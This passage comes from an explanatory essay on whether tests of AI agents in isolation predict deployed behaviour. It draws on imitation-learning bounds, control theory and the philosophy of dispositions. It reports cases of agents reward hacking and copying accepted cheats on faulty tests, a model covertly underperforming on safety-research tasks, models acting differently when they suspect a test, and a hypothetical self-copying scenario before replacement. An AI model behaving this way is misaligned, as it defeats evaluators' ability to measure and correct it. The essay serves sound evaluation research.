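The two bounds are consistent. $Te$ bounds the probability that the imitator's history diverges from the expert's, while $T^2e$ bounds the total cost. After diverging, the imitator may incur a cost of up to 1 at every remaining step, or up to $T$ in total, and multiplying this by $Te$ gives $T^2e$.

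Real losses can be well below the bound and still be serious. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it always sees the correct previous item, it makes an average of one mistake in 100 items. If it reads its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

The extra cost depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uTe$, provided that $e$ is measured in situations the imitator itself reaches. With $u = 3$ and the same $T$ and $e$, this bound is only 3. A coding agent that can undo a bad edit has a small $u$, but an agent that has emailed a customer list to the wrong person may not.

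Later results for long runs are more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how much expert data an imitator needs, instead of taking its error rate as given. If the expert's actions are not random, the imitator can in principle represent the expert exactly, and it uses one rule at every step, then the reward it loses relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the run length $T$. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed range, this loss does not grow with $T$ at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation worse.

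Language models use the same weights at every step, which is the favourable case. But they learn from people whose choices vary. For experts who act randomly, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

### Histories outside the test

None of these bounds covers untested contexts that the new loop reaches. An agent could behave perfectly in every tested context and arbitrarily badly in an untested one. Experiments on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions, show that this is a practical problem.

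*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated its stock-trading simulation with newer models. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

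Then Menon and colleagues gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. The good results in the first test were therefore weak evidence of how most of the models would take over another agent's work.

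All the models inherited the same drifted history, so the sizes of these effects could be specific to that transcript. They also inherited its investments. In a related test, models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones they already held, which counted as drift. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt explicitly told it to use the entire budget, including current holdings.

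An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the original instructions to favour low emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A company that changes an agent's instructions midway through a job would create this kind of context.

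### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Control theory offers a way to predict where a loop will settle without following every possible run. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If every step lowers $V$ by at least a fixed fraction, every run approaches the target. For example, under the rule $x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 2$, the distance from 10 can serve as $V$ because it shrinks by a fifth each step.

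A random system may keep leaving its target, so a useful condition allows for a small push away from it. If

$$E[V_{t+1} \mid x_t] \le \lambda V_t + c, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

in every state, the long-run average of $V$ is at most $c/(1-\lambda)$. For the first hostile agent, let $V$ be 1 after a hostile reply and 0 after a calm one. The condition holds with $c = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.93\,r$, which gives the same three long-run figures as before. It also shows what a designer could change. Lowering $r$, perhaps with a filter that softens hostile messages, helps even if the model stays the same.

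Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter definition for agents. They call a run stable if its expected distance from the set of goal-consistent states never increases. A run inside the set has distance zero, so it must never leave. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of a hostile reply would therefore count as unstable even with the calmest partner, however quickly it recovered. Allowing a constant such as $c$ would avoid this.

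Either condition is difficult to apply to text. The tester needs a sensible measure of distance between contexts and must show that the inequality holds in every context, not just on average across those in a log. Engineers can do this for a motor because its state is a few numbers and the laws of physics describe how that state changes.

Physical systems that include a language model can avoid part of the problem by restricting what the model controls. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model occasionally changes targets or settings, while a conventional controller makes the fast adjustments. The paper treats the model's mistakes as a disturbance and relies on *input-to-state stability*, the property that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation. Suppose a model chooses a building's target temperature, the software limits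 its choice to between 18 and 22 degrees, and the heating system keeps rooms within half a degree of the target. The rooms then stay between 17.5 and 22.5 degrees whatever the model writes.

Du and Chan call their general argument a design template rather than a theorem, and name the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Their approach also has no obvious counterpart for an agent that outputs emails or patches, because nobody has a limit on the effects of an email comparable to the half-degree limit.

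Some researchers estimate stability from data instead. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the output probabilities of three open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. Over runs of about eight to ten turns, the divergence $D_t$ fluctuated without growing steadily. They then fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

and took a negative $b$ as evidence of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at $-a/b$. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

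The effect of the reminders is useful to know, but a negative slope is weak evidence for a restoring force. If $D_t$ were 20 plus independent random noise at each turn, the fit would still give $b = -1$ and an equilibrium of 20, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. As with attractors, a deliberate disturbance would be a better test. The comparison with GPT-4.1 also would not detect any drift that the two models shared. In some runs, drift resumed after the reminders, so behaviour in a longer deployment could be quite different.

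### A reachable output is not a likely one

In control theory, an outcome is *reachable* from a starting state if some input leads to it, and a system is *controllable* if every outcome is reachable from every starting state. Two papers from 2023 applied these ideas to prompts.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for short prompts that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. For three open models with up to 40 billion weights, prompts of at most ten tokens could do this for the passage's actual next token in at least 97 per cent of cases. They could do it for any of the 75 tokens that were originally most likely at least 85 per cent of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

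These are results about what a search can find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and the definition needs only one that works. How often an outcome occurs in use depends on how often each input occurs:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_{\text{inputs}} P(\text{input})\; P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{input})$$

A prompt that guarantees a harmful reply but occurs in one conversation in a million adds only one harmful reply per million conversations. Reachability matters much more if an attacker is searching for that prompt. Even without an attacker, an outcome that is unlikely at each step can become likely over a long run. The first hostile agent, for example, has an 87 per cent chance of giving at least one hostile reply in 100, even if its partner never provokes it.

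In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences and argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability". They then define a stronger property, almost certain reachability, and derive conditions under which a chatbot has it. They leave the stability of the resulting loop for later work.

More recent work has made reachability depend on a stated distribution of inputs. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, sample inputs, run the conversation and record which outcomes occur. If there are $N$ possible outcomes and the tester wants to see every one that has probability at least $p$, with confidence $1 - \delta$, then

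$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples suffice. For ten outcomes, $p = 0.05$ and 95 per cent confidence, this is 104 samples. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works.

In one experiment, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality, then told each model how formal its story was and repeated the request. Without examples, none could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback included both the requested score and their story's score.

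Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer if the distribution of inputs, the set of starting contexts or the way of scoring outputs changes. A tester who wants to predict behaviour in a different loop must therefore sample from that loop or measure one-step responses in contexts like those the loop will produce.

### What the outputs reveal about the state

Prediction also requires knowing the agent's current state. A system is *observable* if its outputs, together with any known inputs, determine its initial state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses the basic loop in which a model reads a window of recent tokens and adds one at a time. Once the model has filled the window with visible text, an observer can reconstruct the window's contents from that text.

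This result doesn't hold when the agent has a hidden system prompt, because different internal histories can then produce the same visible output. Suppose one agent has a hidden instruction to retaliate after the third insult and another doesn't. Their replies could be identical until the third insult, so analysing the earlier conversation wouldn't tell the agents apart. A tester with access to the scaffold can log the instruction, but a customer who sees only the chat may have to provoke the agent to find out.

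### Reward hacking that needs a loop

Some problems are hard to see in a single call because they develop through repeated feedback. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in a score instead of doing what the score is supposed to measure. It often arises in training. But according to *COBALT* (2026), a study of coding models, Pan and colleagues, among others, described a form in 2024 that requires no change to the weights. In this *in-context reward hacking*, a model repeatedly revises its work in response to vague or faulty feedback and moves away from what its user wanted.

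Suppose an agent repeatedly revises a report to raise its score from an automated judge, and the score is the report's quality plus twice the amount of impressive-sounding padding. Each revision adds 0.1 units of padding and lowers the quality by 0.05, so the score rises by 0.15. After ten revisions, the score is 1.5 higher and the quality is 0.5 lower. A test of one revision might miss the 0.05 loss among ordinary variation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which the judge's score likewise kept rising while the true quality fell.

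*COBALT* uses faulty test cases to examine the problem. Unlike the coding agent with the invoices, the model cannot change the tests, but it can change its program to pass a wrong one. Even recent models often did so. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The one-step response already contains the tendency that produces this behaviour, but a single call on a fresh task doesn't bring it out because the context lacks an earlier attempt and a score. A tester could measure the response to contexts that include both, then calculate the effect of ten revisions, though small biases would need many samples.

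### Drift in long deployments

Long deployments can also put agents in situations that short tests leave out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its role or from what the user currently wants. In one case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lowering prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and eventually went broke.

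Real customers notice what works and try again, so the agent's concessions probably changed the requests it later received. In the notation of the hostile agent example, $r$ may itself rise during the deployment. A scripted customer who asked for one discount would not reproduce this loop.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, argue that long tasks themselves create pressure to break rules, as obstacles accumulate and time or other resources run out. In their experiments, GPT-4o's average adherence to safety rules fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 0.224. But they created the pressure by designing tasks in which following the rules made success inefficient or impossible. The results are evidence of how these older models respond to such situations. To predict violations in a real deployment, one would also need to know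 how often the deployment itself produces such situations.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of long-running groups, ran five simulated towns for 15 days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, and agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a single-model town. These results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Each town was run only once, with live news and weather as inputs, so the study cannot show how much of the difference would recur if the towns were run again.

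### When memory, tools or weights change

Adding memory changes the contexts that the model reads but not its one-step response. It also lengthens the history that the error bound must cover. An agent that takes 50 turns a day and starts fresh each day has runs of 50 steps. If it keeps its notes for a year, the year is one run of 18,250 steps, and keeping the bound at 10 percentage points requires an $e$ of about 1 in 180,000.

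An agent can store the right facts and still fail to use them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines *state drift* as acting on an outdated version of a fact when the update is already in the context. Better retrieval cannot fix this, because the agent already has the information. It is unclear how common state drift is, because judge models from different companies agreed only modestly on which failures to count.

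The rule for updating a memory can matter as much as its contents. In Subaharan's *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), a scaffold tracked an agent's mood as a set of numbers and inserted them into each prompt. In a scripted conversation that turned hostile and then friendly, the mood recovered in all five runs with moderate inertia and in none of five with high inertia, with the same model weights throughout. The scaffold's update rule largely determined those numbers, so the result reflects the scaffold more than the small model inside it.

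New tools change the agent's environment and its context, because the scaffold describes each tool to the model. The effect can be large even when the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. In *Emergence World*, agents could also write new tools and vote to make them available to everyone. A tester can't list in advance all the actions available to such an agent or measure how it will use them.

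Changing an agent's weights changes its one-step response, so none of the old measurements can be relied on without checking. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe training on human feedback as a control loop, with the model as the system and the training algorithm as its controller. If developers train the next version on the results of deployment, the agent's ordinary loop runs inside this slower one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) warns that this training could progressively reinforce exploits that happened to succeed.

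A tester can run a new version of an agent on saved contexts and compare its outputs with the old version's. This is a good first check, but the old version helped shape those contexts. The new version may soon reach different ones, so the tester also needs to let it run and measure its responses in the contexts it produces.

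## Whether behaviour in isolation reveals a disposition

Running an agent with no task, or with only a copy of itself, is cheap, and models often behave differently from one another when testers do it. It's tempting to treat these differences as facts about the models that will still hold in deployment, when the agents have users, tools and colleagues. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. When an agent receives no external input, its behaviour is due to the agent.
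2. That behaviour is stable, and it differs between models.
3. What is due to the agent carries over to deployment.

Therefore, isolation reveals the agent's dispositions.

An isolated run reveals a disposition in a trivial sense, because it shows how the agent tends to behave in that near-empty context. But testers usually want to know how the agent will behave in other contexts.

### A glass on a shelf and a thermostat in a warm room

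Suppose a fragile glass and a steel cup stand on a shelf and nobody ever strikes them. Both are perfectly stable, since neither does anything, so no amount of watching will show which is fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing's actual behaviour seems never to be necessary for it to have its dispositions.

The *simple conditional analysis* explains why watching a glass on a shelf doesn't show whether it is fragile. Under this analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response under some condition if and only if it would give that response if the condition held. The glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, and no one strikes it while it sits on the shelf.

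A thermostat set to 20 degrees sends no signal in a well-insulated room that is already at 20 degrees, and neither does a thermostat with a cut wire. A tester can tell them apart without adding any input during the run by starting the room at 15 degrees, because only the working thermostat will turn on the heating.

Some of an agent's dispositions, like a thermostat's, show only under certain conditions. An unforced loop will show how an agent deals with its own broken patch only if the run happens to produce one or the tester puts one in the starting context. Isolated runs can therefore reveal a lot if their starting points vary enough. However, a run that starts with a broken patch no longer has the empty starting context that made it plausible to attribute all of the behaviour to the agent.

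Even a near-empty run has a prompt and a scaffold, and no input to a language model is neutral, so the behaviour is never due to the model alone. The best reply to this objection is to compare several models in the same scaffold, since any difference beyond chance must then come from the models. But this only explains the difference in that scaffold. In another, the same models could behave alike or differ in the opposite direction, just as the glass and the steel cup behave alike until someone strikes them.

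### Stable in one setting

Evidence is mixed on whether isolated behaviour is stable. Three of Szeider's six models followed a single pattern in all their runs, but small changes in wording altered the rates in Kozachek and Srivastava's much larger test. A tester might still find a measure that hardly varies from run to run, but psychologists have argued for decades about what such stability would establish.

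In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty or friendliness predict behaviour poorly. The correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and in another seldom exceeded about 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been looking at behaviour on single occasions, which varies a lot by chance. When he averaged people's behaviour over many occasions, the averages were highly stable.

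A standard formula shows how averaging does this. If scores from two single occasions correlate at $r$, and all occasions are of the same kind, then two averages of $k$ occasions each correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, averages over 16 occasions correlate at 0.8.

A tester can use the same method by running each model many times, but averaging over isolated runs makes only the isolation score more reliable. Suppose that, across models, the true average tendency in isolation correlates at 0.3 with the true average tendency in deployment, and that two runs of a model in the same setting correlate at 0.2. With one run in each setting, the expected correlation between isolation and deployment scores is 0.06. With sixteen runs in each, it is 0.24. More runs can't raise it above 0.3, so a tester who wants a higher correlation has to sample other situations.

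### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have found cases in which even a test under the right condition gives the wrong answer about a disposition. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In 1994, C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple conditional analysis classifies it as live, although it is dead. Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that this works only if the change happens while the conductor is still touching the wire. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead just before contact. A *fink* adds or removes a disposition under the condition that would test for it.

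A scaffold can act as a fink. Suppose it normally calls a permissive model but switches to a cautious one whenever a message mentions medicines. The permissive model would give dangerous advice about doses, but users never see that advice because their questions trigger the switch.

Lewis repaired the analysis by requiring that the thing keep the property responsible for the response. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives a version in which a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if it underwent the stimulus and kept $B$ for long enough, the stimulus and $B$ would together cause the response. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as the free electrons in a live wire. For a model, the natural choice for $B$ is its weights. The tester should therefore turn off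 the switch and ask the permissive model directly.

This doesn't solve a second kind of problem. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, even though its internal structure is unchanged. Mark Johnston called the packing a *mask*, and Alexander Bird called the same kind of thing an *antidote*. In Bird's example, which *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll, 2017) discusses, a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but an antidote can stop the damage in time. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that leads to the response.

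There are also *mimics*, which produce the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a person who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it, even though it is not fragile.

These distinctions help a tester who wants to know whether a coding agent tends to alter failing tests:

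| What the scaffold does | What the files show | Counterpart | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes faulty patches before the model sees any failure | No altered tests | A glass that nobody strikes | The model's response to a failure |
| Switches to another model when a test fails | No altered tests | A fink | Which model answered each call |
| Discards any changes to test files | No altered tests | A mask | The model's output before the scaffold discards it |
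| Runs a clean-up script that deletes failing tests | Missing tests | A mimic | Which program made the change |

Isolation can itself hide a disposition, as it may have done with Kozachek and Srivastava's agents, which could not ask a user for instructions.

Some philosophers deny that masks and finks refute the simple analysis. According to Choi and Gundersen, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck. Kroll finds this hard to reconcile with how many people have the opposite intuition. The dispute makes little difference to a tester, because both sides agree about when the glass would break. Choi and Gundersen's more specific wording is still a good habit, because it produces claims that someone can check, such as "alters failing tests when the scaffold lets the changes stand".

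### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Lewis assumed that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature would share them. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are *extrinsic*. Without changing internally, a key can lose its disposition to open a particular front door when someone changes the lock, and a city can become less vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it.

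Two copies of a model with the same weights are intrinsic duplicates. Suppose one works in a scaffold with access to a customer database, and the other doesn't. The first may be disposed to leak customers' addresses, while the second has no addresses to leak. If this disposition is extrinsic, no test of the model alone can establish it.

Some philosophers say that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps when the lock on the door changes. McKitrick rejects this view. A defender of isolation can similarly argue that the model's disposition is to reveal addresses when they are in its context and someone asks for them, which a tester can measure with invented addresses. Either way, a company that wants to know whether its product will leak addresses also needs to know whether the scaffold puts real ones where the model can access them.

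Lewis, following Martin, describes paired dispositions, in which two things respond to each other's presence and jointly produce a result. The ending of a conversation may be such a joint result, since Ko and Geiping's models often ended debates differently with different partners.

### What one accepted cheat brought out

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how far real agents' behaviour changes between isolation and company, using cheating on programming problems. In each problem, one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program produce the wrong answer.

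When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the software marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat doesn't explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions also said that the software accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Some problems may also be easier to cheat on, which would make both the teammate and the agent that reads the record more likely to cheat. Later experiments deal with this by planting records, so that the tester decides whether the record contains a cheat. In one, a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from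 44 to 96 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. At the 5 per cent level, this result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5 per cent in such cases. The two models were only 7 percentage points apart when agents worked alone, but they were at opposite extremes when agents could see an accepted cheat.

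The weights of gpt-5.6-luna never changed, so it was disposed to copy accepted cheats all along, and the test of agents working alone missed that disposition.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, and recommends letting them see other agents' graded work. In many of the experiments, the teammates' work was text that Vaid had planted in a file, so a tester can study one agent at a time without a live team, provided its context contains the sort of material it will meet in deployment.

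The experiments also show that a tendency can persist through one conversation without being a lasting trait. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

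All these rates come from problems that no honest program could pass. They don't measure how often a deployed agent faces such a problem or sees a colleague's cheat accepted.

The description of a task can change how an agent performs. In *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The code did the same thing in both versions. OpenAI changed only names, comments and documentation, according to the Chinese news site ITHome, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing, according to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed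 essentially no gap. A tester who used only one framing could not have seen the difference.

### Why questionnaires miss what agents do

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, without involving an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests lack *construct validity*, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way.

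To predict an agent's behaviour from a model's answers, a tester must assume that the answers reflect how the model will behave in a scaffold, and that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They point to differences between the two settings in what the model reads, what actions it can take, whether it gets feedback over many steps, and how the scaffold guides its reasoning.

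One example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire version describes the situation in a few sentences, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. The agent version puts the model in a cluttered workspace with messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of deployment files, and a cheerful email saying that a new version arrives tomorrow. Nobody asks the agent anything or points out that it could copy itself. To face the same choice, it would have to work out from the email that it will be replaced and think of copying itself.

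They also cite evidence that models often give different answers when the same situation is described in different words. If one wording gets the answer that the model would copy itself and another gets the answer that it wouldn't, at least one answer is a wrong prediction of what the model would do in that situation. In other studies they cite, models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents.

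This last finding is stronger evidence than some of their other examples, which show that scaffolds make models more capable. A model that solves more puzzles with a scaffold hasn't necessarily become more or less honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether answers carry over to agents.

An isolation probe avoids part of this problem. It records what the agent does, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict itself, and it can use the same scaffold as the finished product. But it still relies on behaviour carrying over between situations, and an agent with no task is in a very unusual one.

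### When the agent recognises a test

An unusual situation may also look like a test. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming on another test. The instructions said the developers would not deploy the model if anyone discovered the underperformance. In some runs, o3 decided to answer honestly only because it correctly inferred that this was a test of its alignment.

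Newer models more often mention that they might be being tested. The news outlet Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did this much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its written reasoning. Because Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, the true rate may be higher still. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this seriously weakened its tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra had, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

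Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real work for a test, the rate in deployment will be about 9.6 per cent. Running the test more often would only make the estimate of 2.8 per cent more precise.

It seems more useful to say that the agent has different dispositions in contexts that look like tests and contexts that don't than to say that suspicion of a test masks its disposition to misbehave. With the first description, a tester can vary how realistic the context is and measure the effect, though this is difficult if the agent recognises tests without mentioning it. None of these reports covers task-free runs, so we don't know how often agents take those runs for tests or whether doing so changes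 their behaviour.

### If-then profiles

Mischel later proposed a way to reconcile stable personalities with changing behaviour. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) drew on observations of children at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, yet one might react aggressively to warnings from adults and the other to approaches from other children. Each child's pattern was somewhat stable over time. Mischel and Shoda describe a person by a profile of if-then statements about what the person tends to do in different situations.

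Vaid's experiment with planted records gives a small profile of this kind for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

With no cheat in view, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra, though with 78 agents in each group the difference could be due to chance. With one cheat in view, gpt-4.1 cheated far more often. Which model is more prone to cheating therefore depends on how often the records it sees contain a cheat. If these rates held in deployment and every record contained either one accepted cheat or none, gpt-5.6-terra would cheat more if fewer than 22 per cent of records contained a cheat, and gpt-4.1 would cheat more if the share were higher.

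This fits an analysis of dispositions by Manley and Wasserman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. On their view, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way under some condition if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that meet the condition. This allows one glass to be more fragile than another, which the simple conditional analysis doesn't. The main objection is that there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to weight them. Someone testing an agent for a particular deployment can weight each case by how often it will occur there.

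An if-then profile, which includes behaviour in isolation as one entry, seems better to measure than a single isolation score. It describes the model's one-step response in categories broad enough to test, and a tester can combine it with how often each situation occurs in a given deployment to predict the model's behaviour there.

Measuring a model's response to each context separately has serious limits. Ten yes-or-no features of a context make 1,024 combinations, and running each one a hundred times would take 102,400 runs. In physics, a law can make most such measurements unnecessary. Coulomb's law gives the force on an electron at any distance from another charge, so nobody has to measure it at every distance. There is no such law for a language model's response to its context.

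It is also hard to know which features of a situation trigger a disposition. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. Testers who planted only cheats they had written themselves would have badly underestimated the tendency. Copying also did not depend on a single cue. When the record contained a cheat with an accepted label, 81 of 84 agents copied it. Removing the sentence about what the software accepts lowered this to 68, and removing the labels lowered it to 74. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated without a cheat to copy after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

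The order of events can also matter. A profile that ignores earlier messages can predict the wrong long-run rate, as the hostile-reply calculation showed. A tester who adds a new condition after every surprise will end up with a profile that fits all the past data but can't predict new behaviour.

### What would validate an isolation probe

Prediction is therefore the right test of an isolation probe too. The tester would run the probe on a set of models, write down what the results imply about the models' behaviour in certain deployments, and only then look at those deployments, which must have played no part in designing the probe. Vaid's procedure is a useful example on a different subject. Before launching each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, the analysis and a prediction interval for each hypothesis, so that the results could clearly contradict the predictions.

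There is some evidence that behaviour in isolation carries over to other settings. Claude Opus 4's blissful state also appeared in some safety tests that gave the model a task or role, though less often than in open-ended conversations between copies. Claude Sonnet 4 is a counterexample, because its behaviour did not carry over even from one task-free scaffold to another.

A validation study would need many models. With six models, the correlation between the probe's scores and behaviour in deployment must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 0.44 for 20 models. Several versions of one model are likely to behave similarly, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

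The isolation probe should also be more accurate than simpler predictions. Suppose guessing the average rate for every model gives an average error of 12 percentage points, the probe gives 11, and 20 short runs in the deployment's own scaffold give only 5. The probe then has some validity but little use. It could still be worth running when nobody knows what the deployment will look like, or when a realistic test would be dangerous.

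A successful probe would be valid for certain behaviours and deployments, not for an agent's dispositions in general. It is most likely to succeed for agents that spend long periods with nothing to do, such as an assistant that keeps running overnight between a user's requests. These agents routinely have an empty context, so a task-free run with the same scaffold, notes and tools tests them under nearly the conditions they will face.
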